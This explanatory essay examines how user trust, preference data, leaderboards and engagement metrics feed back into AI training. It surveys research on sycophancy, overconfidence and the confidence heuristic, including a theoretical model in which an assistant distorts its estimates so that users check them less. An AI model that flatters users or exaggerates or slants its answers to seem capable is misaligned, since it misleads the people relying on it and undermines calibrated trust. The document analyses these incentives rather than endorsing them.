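# Feedback Loops Between User Trust and AI Developers' Incentives to Maximise Engagement and Perceived Intelligence

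## How users' trust reaches back into the making of AI models

AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and give advice in conversation. Developers build the models behind these assistants partly from people's reactions, such as which of two answers they picked, whether they clicked the thumbs-up, and whether they came back the next day. The result is a trust loop, in which people's trust in what they read affects their reactions, developers use those reactions to shape the next model, and that model affects people's trust.

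The loop can do harm when people trust answers partly because they sound sure or agree with the user. A developer who follows users' reactions may then end up with a model that seems better than it is, and many people would be using it. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said that people now send ChatGPT about one search-like query for every five queries they send Google.

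### Trust, perceived intelligence and calibration

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Either can exist without the other. For example, a person can have good evidence for trusting someone who does not deserve it. Philosophers mostly discuss trust in people, and many hold that we rely on an alarm clock rather than trust it, because a clock can disappoint us but not betray us. A looser sense is enough for chat assistants: a user trusts an assistant to the degree that they act on its answers without checking them. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for describing how well developers have established that a system is trustworthy, ties trustworthiness to a particular task, so the same model may deserve trust on grammar but not on drug doses.

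Ideally, users' trust would match the system's real abilities and limits, which *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls calibrated trust. People find this hard to achieve by reading alone. In the experiment behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. They gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, and their trust in the two differed even less. Both differences were statistically reliable, so participants could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but only slightly.

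Perceived intelligence is how capable users judge a model to be, as distinct from how often it is right. The two are related. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, cites earlier experiments in which people judged more reliable in-car assistants to be more intelligent. But perceived intelligence can also change independently of accuracy. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after seeing a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, while the quality of the finished work depended only on which model people used.

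A model's calibration is the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 70% confidence each time. It is well calibrated if 70 answers are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 50 are.

A model can be calibrated without being very accurate. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but gives 95% confidence for every answer. Another answers only 60 correctly, but gives 90% confidence for fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other fifty, of which 15 are right. The first model is more accurate, but the second is calibrated, so its user can tell which answers to check. Someone who reads one answer from each will probably not see this difference, because calibration shows up only over many answers.

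### Sounding sure, agreeing and keeping the conversation going

Users can favour a model because it sounds confident. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that language models can produce fluent and confident text even when the content is incomplete, unsupported or wrong. A reader who does not know the subject has little besides the tone to judge it by.

A model can also win users' favour through sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating them beyond what the facts support. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model different instructions and then pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But people who then discussed policy questions or revised emails with these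 assistants found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than any other and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. However, they were rating an assistant's manner on tasks with few right answers, and they also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, so they may have been marking down its bluntness. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one.

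Users may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most could not tell them apart.

The remaining way is to prolong the conversation with a closing question, a joke or an offer to do more. For some products, this is the declared aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal Meta used was whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

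These habits often occur together, but they are separate. A model can sound sure while disagreeing ("No, that is certainly wrong") or hedge while agreeing ("You may well be right, I can't tell"). It can also keep someone talking with a closing question, without agreeing or sounding sure. Evidence that users reward agreement therefore does not show that they reward confidence, which has been studied much less.

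### How a developer makes and chooses a model

A chat model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it language and a great deal of knowledge, but it learns to behave like an assistant in later stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those stages in unusual detail. The company published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

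Next, the model is fine-tuned on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores combine several reward signals. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights matter as much as the list. If liking counts for enough relative to correctness, a charming wrong answer will score higher than a correct one that users like less.

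People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers commonly use a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The reward model learns from preference data, which are records of people's choices between answers and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If those people mistook other traits for quality, the reward model can learn the same mistake.

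OpenAI then tests the finished candidate model. Offline evaluations measure mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed sets of questions, and the company treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talk to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch, but in early 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. The tests were therefore unlikely to block a model that had only become more confident. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch.

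The last step is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one so that the developer can compare their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. If the results satisfy the people in charge, they release the model to everyone. Users' reactions therefore influence both the model's training and the company's decision whether to release it.

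### Three channels back to the developer

Preference data are the most direct channel, since they can feed straight into training.

Users' trust also reaches developers through public rankings. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Its operator, LMArena, tells voters that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in saying so, because it sells evaluations, a service that was earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). But Constantin also reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard, and there are signs that developers care about their rank. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal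 "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025). Search Engine Journal noted that Gemini 3 had been beating ChatGPT on several benchmarks, according to Google's own figures and outside leaderboards. In his memo, Altman asked for a better day-to-day product, including personalisation, speed and reliability, so the rankings may have been only part of what worried him.

A high ranking can also influence users by raising their opinion of a model before they try it. The descriptions that swayed participants in the study by Morabito and colleagues included capability scores that the researchers had calculated from Arena's leaderboards.

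Engagement metrics, the third channel, are measures of use such as daily active users, return rate and time spent. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. These increases could come from people finding more uses for a good tool or from people no longer checking its answers.

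All of these channels share the weakness that users may judge results they cannot check. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users' feedback, offers the rule of thumb that a user's verdict should be trusted only when the user can check the result.

### One answer, once round the loop

If someone asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, a hedged answer might be, "Probably overwatering, but a lack of nitrogen looks much the same. See whether the soil is still wet two days after watering before you change anything." A confident answer might be, "It's overwatering. Water half as often and the plant will recover." If overwatering is the cause in 70 cases out of 100, both answers name the most likely cause, but only the hedged one allows for the other 30.

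The user sees the two answers side by side and has to choose weeks before what happens to the plant shows which was right. Suppose 60 users in 100 pick the confident answer. (The figure is invented, and whether people really choose this way is an empirical question.) A reward model is trained on these choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which is standard for such data and which Meta's team used, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A 60% preference therefore means that the confident answer scores about 0.4 higher.

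Reinforcement learning now pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. How far it moves depends on the strength of that penalty, usually written β. In the textbook version of this training, the odds of the confident answer grow by a factor of e^(d/β), where d is the gap between the two answers' scores. If the model began by writing each version half the time, a penalty of 1 brings the confident version to 60% of answers, the same share as in the votes. A penalty of 0.2 brings it to about 88%, so a weak penalty can turn a mild preference among users into a strong tendency in the model.

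The developer then tests the candidate model. An offline evaluation that checks only the diagnosis marks both versions correct. An expert tester may feel that the model has become a little overconfident. In the A/B test, more people click the thumbs-up, and perhaps more come back. Meta reads the results of its tests after seven days, which is too soon for a plant to recover or die. Suppose the developer releases the model.

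OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". Seventy of our hundred plant owners follow the firm advice, see new green leaves and trust the assistant more. The other thirty watch their plants decline. Some blame the assistant, while others blame the light or themselves, or never connect the decline with the advice. If trust rises on balance, people may check the assistant's answers less and favour the confident version a little more often in the next round of votes.

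### Why a loop need not tighten

The size of that last "a little more often" matters most. Loop gain measures it as the ratio of each shift in a model's manner to the shift one cycle earlier. Suppose the first cycle raises the share of confident answers by ten percentage points. With a gain of 0.5, the next cycle adds five points, the one after that adds 2.5, and the total increase levels off at 20. With a gain of 1.2, the cycles add 10, then 12, then 14.4 points, and the share keeps growing until something stops it.

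The loop's gain is roughly the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can keep it small. If more confident answers barely change how much people trust the assistant, or if added trust barely changes their votes, the loop has little effect. The gain can be negative when users who have had bad advice start to prefer hedged answers. A developer who trains repeatedly on the same fixed preferences can produce a steady drift towards confidence without any change in users' trust, so such a drift would not prove that the loop is strong.

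Developers can also weaken the feedback loop, sometimes because a metric has worsened. On conversations from real users, a reward model rated the twelfth version of Meta's chat characters above the previous version 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had usually stayed between 50% and 65%. But in the A/B test, the depth of people's engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they set a ceiling of 65% for later versions. The case concerns entertaining characters rather than factual answers, and the correction came only because engagement, which Meta wanted to raise, had fallen. The same test would not flag a model that sounded too sure but lost no users because of it.

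People who accept that the feedback loop exists disagree about its effects. Some think it reinforces itself, because users' approval rewards models more for sounding right than for being right, and each new model leads users to approve of more answers that sound right. Others think users' choices are a sound guide, because people return to what works for them, so a developer who follows those choices will mostly build better models. A third group blames rankings and benchmarks that reward the wrong qualities, and thinks better measurement could fix them.

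## The view that approval rewards sounding right over being right

The case for a self-reinforcing loop begins with the timing of feedback. Users can tell at once whether an answer sounds confident and agrees with them, but they learn whether it was right much later, or never. They usually vote, click or return before then, so this feedback may mostly reflect how the answer came across.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to sycophancy. In the experiments, people trusted agreeable assistants more and were more willing to use them again, even though the advice made them less willing to repair their conflicts. The researchers say this creates "perverse incentives". Developers train models for immediate satisfaction, which has probably already made the models more sycophantic. Sycophancy then attracts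 and keeps users, so developers have little reason to remove it. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

However, the experiments measured users, so any claim about how developers respond is an inference. "Little reason" may also be too strong, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in 2025.

### Why competition might not correct the problem

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that customers can't reward the developer that is right most often, because they have no reliable way to tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one with the same marketing. They compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are lemons worth $4,000, but they all look alike. A careful buyer will offer no more than the average, $7,000.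 Owners of good cars then keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons. In the same way, a developer that pays for safety teams and thorough testing can't charge more for the result, while a rival can make the same claims without the expense.

Publishing more information may not help. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, and a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Investors seem to have the same trouble as customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. They propose independent certification as the remedy.

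The comparison with used cars fits only part of the trust loop. Akerlof's buyers know they can't judge a car's quality, so they pay less for every car, whereas users in a trust loop trust too much. The lemons argument can explain why a developer would spend too little on accuracy, but not why the result would impress users.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the developer of an assistant that people rely on for months is in the position of a fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions for someone who can't adequately protect their own interests, and must not let private interests steer those decisions. The developer controls the assistant's training, personality and memory, while users can't inspect any of this to see whether it serves them.

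On this account, signals that track whether users benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first only a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the ratings mislead and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start, even if nobody is harmed. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from, which is wrong even if the venture succeeds.

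Lange thinks the conflict is harder to contain in AI than in finance. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, whereas in a commercial assistant "the engagement metric is also the optimisation target". That describes Meta's chat characters well, but it is less clearly true of ChatGPT. OpenAI says return visits show usefulness. If that is right, they are a harmless signal, but otherwise they are subject to the conflict Lange describes. Lange accepts that training on people's ratings produces sycophancy whatever the developer's business model, so removing the commercial motive would not be enough to end it.

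### Why people take confidence for knowledge

This matters because users may not reliably approve of the right answers. For confident answers, the usual reason to doubt that they do is the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who had each estimated the chance that several stocks would rise. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

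The advisers' confidence also affected how much the students thought the advisers knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls the students thought the advisers had made. An adviser who gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and one who gives it 95% are both correct if it rises, so greater confidence alone shouldn't improve an adviser's record. The heuristic can therefore raise perceived intelligence as well as liking.

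Some people distrust highly confident forecasts. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting but wrong answers. People who did badly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. Advisers could also seem more expert with lower average confidence, as long as their confidence varied more from one forecast to the next.

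Preference data combine all these people's choices, so a confident answer could win votes from some users and lose them from others. A model that sounded confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones might even beat one that sounded confident on everything. But thoughtful users may not reliably penalise overconfidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy hard thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

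### Advisers who compete for customers

If confidence sells, advisers who compete for customers have a reason to show more of it. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this in experiments where people tried to sell their advice. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (2009), which reproduces a New Scientist report on Moore's research, describes one such experiment. Volunteers earned money for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

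The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the rounds went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

The experiment amounts to a small trust loop without any AI. Buyers rewarded confidence, advisers responded by sounding surer, and buyers then chose again. Eight rounds are too few to show whether the advisers' precision would have levelled off, so we can't tell whether the loop gain was above or below 1.

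The escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser's advice. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers paired with one customer were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell, but competition made it worse. In a third study, competition had the same effect even when the advisers differed in quality.

If this carries over to AI, side-by-side votes such as Arena's should push models towards confidence harder than A/B tests do, because each user in an A/B test gets only one version. But the guesses were hidden, so in the first round the buyers had little besides confidence to help them choose between advisers, whereas a chat user reading a full answer may notice a mistake or a weak reason.

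Following the most confident adviser is also often sensible. Moore pointed out that precision and expertise tend to go together, since people give narrower ranges of answers on subjects they know well. But confidence is a less reliable sign of expertise when advisers have other reasons to sound sure, as they do in a market that pays for confidence.

### Why agreement can look like intelligence

One theory of sycophancy does not depend on users making mistakes. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed that news organisations can slant their reports towards what their audience already believes even when readers want only the truth and take no pleasure in having their beliefs confirmed. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement.

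The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant. Suppose a user is deciding between A and B and thinks A is 80% likely to be right. She is new to the assistant and thinks it is equally likely to be always right or to guess at random. By her estimate, an assistant that is always right has an 80% chance of saying A, and one that guesses has a 50% chance. If the assistant says A, the probability that it is always right rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If it says B, the probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Her reasoning is correct, and it leads her to think the assistant is more intelligent when it agrees with her.

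The effect looks large when the weaker source guesses at random, but in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model that source also has useful information. If the weaker source is right 90% of the time, agreement raises the chance that a source is perfect to only 52%, and disagreement lowers it to 43%. The reward for agreeing should therefore shrink as the worst assistants on the market improve.

A less reliable source that cares about its reputation has a reason to say what its audience already believes, even when its own information points the other way. The more firmly the audience holds the belief, the stronger that reason is. This can leave everyone worse off, including the source. Sycophancy in AI models therefore doesn't prove that users want flattery.

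However, real people may not draw this inference. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested it on 307 participants, who guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten. Six or seven of the balls were green and the rest were blue. A robot adviser, equally likely to be always right or right only half the time, gave free advice on the first ball. Participants then decided whether to pay for its advice on a second. With seven green balls, a robot that had said green was 58% likely to be the kind that was always right, compared with 38% for one that had said blue. At the price offered, a rational participant would have paid for more advice only if the robot had said green.

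In fact, participants bought about as often in both cases, and about half did not change their opinion of the robot. They did use its advice in their guesses, though. This is evidence against the purely rational account, but it comes from a setting where nobody had an opinion to defend or a reason to care about the colour. Bregolin and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun, in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched their own views on investing. Users may therefore reward agreement because they like it or find it convincing, rather than because they have worked out what it implies about the source.

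### When a company wants its assistant to look as good as advertised

Gentzkow and Shapiro's news firms choose between two verdicts. Many questions call for an estimate instead, and Xiaoyu Cheng and Reshidi show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) that the same wish to look reliable can then have the opposite effect. They start from advertising. A company may announce that its assistant answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly, but this is weak evidence of how well it handles tax or law. The user doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable on her subject, and the company would like her to think it is.

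Suppose a user expects a roof repair to cost $10,000, and an assistant finds evidence pointing to $12,000. A sensible estimate lies between the two, closer to $12,000 if the evidence is good. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, an assistant as good as advertised moves 97% of the way towards its evidence, while the one the user actually has should move only 30% of the way. For the roof repair, the advertised assistant would estimate $11,940 and the real one, if honest, $10,600. Better assistants therefore tend to give bolder answers, and a user who knows this will take a cautious answer as a sign of a weaker assistant.

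The company decides in advance, through training, how the assistant will turn its own best estimate into an answer. It wants the rule that leaves the user, on average, as convinced as possible that she has the advertised assistant. Three things can reduce her conviction:

- The answers may cluster more closely around what she expected than the advertised assistant's would.
- She may check an answer. The weaker assistant's estimates miss by more, so even an honest one tends to do badly.
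- If the company has distorted the answer, a check also exposes the added error, and the damage grows with the square of the distortion.

Nothing in this calculation rewards agreement.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company does best by multiplying each answer's distance from her expectation by a fixed factor greater than 1. With no checks, the factor is √(0.97/0.30), or about 1.8, which gives the weaker assistant's answers the same spread as the advertised assistant's. An honest answer of $10,600 becomes about $11,080. If she checks a quarter of all answers, the factor falls to about 1.19. Even if she checks every answer, it is about 1.06, which gives $10,640. A small stretch always benefits the company, because the improvement in how good the assistant looks is proportional to the size of the stretch, while the damage from a check grows with the square of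 that size.

Cheng and Reshidi call this exaggeration, by which they mean only that an answer is further from what the user expected than the assistant's evidence warrants. The answer need not express more certainty, so the theory is about bold answers rather than overconfident ones.

Suppose that she checks surprising answers more often. She might accept $10,200 without checking but look into $13,000. Answers close to her expectation then usually go unchecked, and avoiding a check is worth a lot because the weaker assistant's estimates in this example typically miss by nearly five times as much as the advertised one's. Moving an answer slightly towards her expectation lowers the chance of a check in proportion to the shift, while the damage from the distortion again grows only with the square of the shift. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the company does best by moving some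 answers closer to her expectation than the evidence warrants, which is how Cheng and Reshidi define sycophancy.

They worked out the best rule for a user who never checks an answer that matches her expectation and who checks very surprising answers about a quarter of the time. That rule is sycophantic for about 85% of the assistant's estimates. It instead exaggerates the most surprising estimates, for which the rate of checking has levelled off.

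The theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It should be weaker where the assistant is almost as good as advertised. It should also be weaker where the assistant knows very little, because its honest answers would all be close to what the user expects and would reveal its ignorance. Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues, who found that models adopt a wrong answer from a self-proclaimed expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This fits the prediction, but models may simply know elementary mathematics too well to be swayed.

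The theory assumes that the user knows which rule the company has chosen and how the advertised assistant would answer, and is unsure only whether she is dealing with that assistant or one that follows the rule. Real users know much less. Cheng and Reshidi also offer no evidence that any company has chosen such a rule. Training on users' reactions might produce one without anyone intending it, but their theory doesn't model that process.

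### What users can check

The theories disagree about how much checking would help. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that a source slants its reports less when its audience is more likely to learn the truth afterwards. They expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in reports on foreign wars or the effects of tax policies. Cheng and Reshidi agree that checks can restrain exaggeration, but conclude that no pattern of checking makes honesty the company's best policy. Selective checking turns the exaggeration into sycophancy, but in their own example, checking every answer cuts it from about 80% to about 6%, a level few users would notice.

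Cheng and Reshidi assume, without measuring it, that people check surprising answers more. The habit is plausible but not always rational. In their theory, a surprising answer is more likely to have come from the better assistant, so a user who only wants an accurate estimate gains less by checking it. She gains more if acting on the surprising answer would have serious downsides, or if other people would blame her for departing from the usual course.

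Radzevick and Moore's results are the strongest reason to doubt that checking is enough. Their buyers evidently learned which advisers had been wrong and still favoured the confident ones. Eight rounds may be too few to judge an adviser. One who claims to be 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time has about a 55% chance of making no more than two mistakes in eight rounds. A user who checks an assistant only now and then could go on trusting an overconfident one for a long time.

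Competition is another point of disagreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect it to reduce slant, because a rival's report can expose a false one. But two conflicting answers don't show by themselves which is wrong. Some of Bregolin and colleagues' participants had two robots, and the experiment's design meant that whenever the robots disagreed, one was perfect and the other was not. With seven green balls, the robot that said green was then 70% likely to be the perfect one, compared with 58% when a single robot said green. For a rational user who can't find out the truth, a second opinion that disagrees therefore adds to the credit of the answer she already believed. (The participants mostly ignored this too, and tended to buy advice from both robots or from neither.)

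The pull towards agreement should therefore vary widely between uses of AI. Someone who asks for a computer program can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks whether they were right in a quarrel may never find out. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, where Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning implies the pull should be strong. Users may reward agreement less where they can soon see mistakes.

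## The view that users' choices are a sound guide

Some people trust users' choices because they think users usually discover a model's mistakes. A model that sounds surer than it should will sooner or later give someone a confident wrong answer, and that person will trust it less or switch to a rival. If this happens often enough, the trust loop corrects itself. A separate argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that adults are entitled to an assistant whose manner they like, so a developer that gives it to them is doing nothing wrong.

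### Confident witnesses who make mistakes

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied what happens to the confidence heuristic once people catch a confident speaker in an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* reports that errors damage the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of uncertain ones. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt. In half the versions, the witness also got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half.

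The students found the sure witness more credible than the doubtful one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was one. A doubtful witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none. In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and switched their trust from the confident one to the uncertain one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else.

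The researchers think people were judging calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy. A witness who was sure and wrong may be so again, so jurors can no longer rely much on that witness's confidence. If the witness had been unsure about the mistaken claim, the doubt was a useful warning.

People also seem to care whether the confidence was justified. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated an experiment by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), this time online. Two witnesses disagreed about who had caused an accident. Both identified the same passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. At first, 63% of the 108 participants believed the confident witness. This share fell to 22% when they learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong person, and returned to 63% when they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who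 was friends with the driver.

In a companion experiment, both witnesses were right about the passenger. Belief in the confident witness still fell from 74% to 49% when security footage showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face. This is good evidence that people dislike bluffing even when the bluff is correct. But the participants needed the footage to recognise the lucky guess, and someone reading a chatbot's answer seldom has comparable evidence.

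Divided attention also limits this vigilance. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a study of preschoolers, describes an earlier experiment in which adults chose the better calibrated of two witnesses only when they could give the task their full attention. Adults under mental load relied on the witness who was always confident, as five- and six-year-olds did. Someone who consults an assistant while doing other work may do the same.

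How a speaker shows confidence also matters. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose a partner for a quiz with a cash prize. Some participants read the candidates' estimates of how well they had done in a practice round, and 68% chose the one who claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% chose the cautious one. Other participants watched videos in which the candidates showed confidence or caution only through posture and voice. In this group, 69% chose the confident candidate at first, and 67% still did after seeing the scores.

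Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. A loud voice isn't a claim that anyone can prove false, and in a later experiment confident body language did count against people when it was clearly tied to a particular claim. A chat assistant that writes "I'm certain it's overwatering" has made a claim of certainty that can be proved false. One that gives the same diagnosis in fluent, orderly paragraphs, without mentioning certainty, may get more of the benefit of confidence with less of the risk. This extrapolates from body language to prose, though, and a reader could well treat any flat statement as a claim of certainty.

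### Advisers whose mistakes are hard to see

Mistakes can only damage trust if people find out about them. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) varied how easily people could find out. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, as in Moore's experiment with competing advisers, but each had only one fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong over five photographs.

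In the first study, 184 people saw the true weight after each of those photographs. They rated confident advisers above cautious ones when the advice was right and below them when it was wrong. The accuracy of the advice affected how far people moved their own estimates towards it, but the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference.

A second study, with 377 people, gave some participants this feedback free, gave others none, and sold it to the rest. Participants without feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a cautious one's. They also found the confident adviser more credible, as these average ratings show:

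| What participants knew about the adviser | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

The participants who had to buy feedback most resemble users who could check an answer but would have to spend time doing so. They gave up one lottery ticket for feedback on each photograph, which was a lot because they could win at most two per photograph. An adviser's confidence discouraged them from buying the feedback that would have shown it was unjustified. Of those with a cautious adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Across all opportunities to buy, people checked the cautious adviser about 32% of the time and the confident one about 13%.

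The wrong advisers in these studies were also extreme, since few real advisers are 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. Sah and colleagues suggest that people may not notice milder overconfidence, which could help explain why the students in Price and Stone's study preferred an adviser who overstated the chances by only about 15 percentage points. Experience may therefore discourage only extreme overconfidence.

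### Trust in an AI system after confident errors

People seem to react to confident errors from AI in much the same way. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had 297 people play versions of a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. The questions were made up, so nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They were then told whether the system's answer was correct.

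A control group saw 60 answers from a system that was right about 70% of the time. The system stated between 45% and 85% confidence when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so its confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was correct. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the eleventh to fifteenth were all wrong and were stated with 70% to 100% confidence.

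Those five errors had a lasting effect. The second group bet about 5 cents a question, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly rather than 89%. They also earned less, at about 4.0 cents a question rather than 5.2. Their bets were no higher after the fortieth question than before it, although the system had returned to normal.

When the system was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, people lowered their bets on both subjects, though by less on the unaffected one. A developer whose model gives confident wrong answers about tax law might therefore also lose some of users' trust in its cooking advice. Five right answers given with low confidence damaged trust less than five confident errors, but they still lowered people's bets and earnings, so hedging every answer is not a safe alternative to overconfidence.

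These results support the self-correcting view more directly than the witness studies do, but the game made errors unusually easy to see because participants always learned the truth within seconds. Even so, one confident error did not lower their bets by a statistically reliable amount. And because people bet on their own verdicts, a low bet shows that they were less sure when to believe the system, but does not show that they would have stopped using it.

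### Customers who check, and users who come back

The commercial version of the argument is that the customers who matter most to a developer notice errors. A company that uses a model to write software can run the software, and one that uses a model to process invoices can check the totals against its books. Both can test rival models on last year's work before signing a contract. A model that presents guesses as facts would do badly on these tests, and its developer would lose the sale. Other users would benefit from the resulting improvements if they get the same model.

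This argument is persuasive for work that a customer can test. But businesses also use models for market analysis and strategy, where a confident mistake may be as hard to spot as in personal advice. The argument also assumes that a model that learns to be careful about invoices will be careful about someone's health, which may not be true.

For ordinary users, the nearest equivalent is return visits, which OpenAI counts as a sign of usefulness. People who feel misled by an assistant can switch to another, so a high return rate is some evidence that most users are satisfied.

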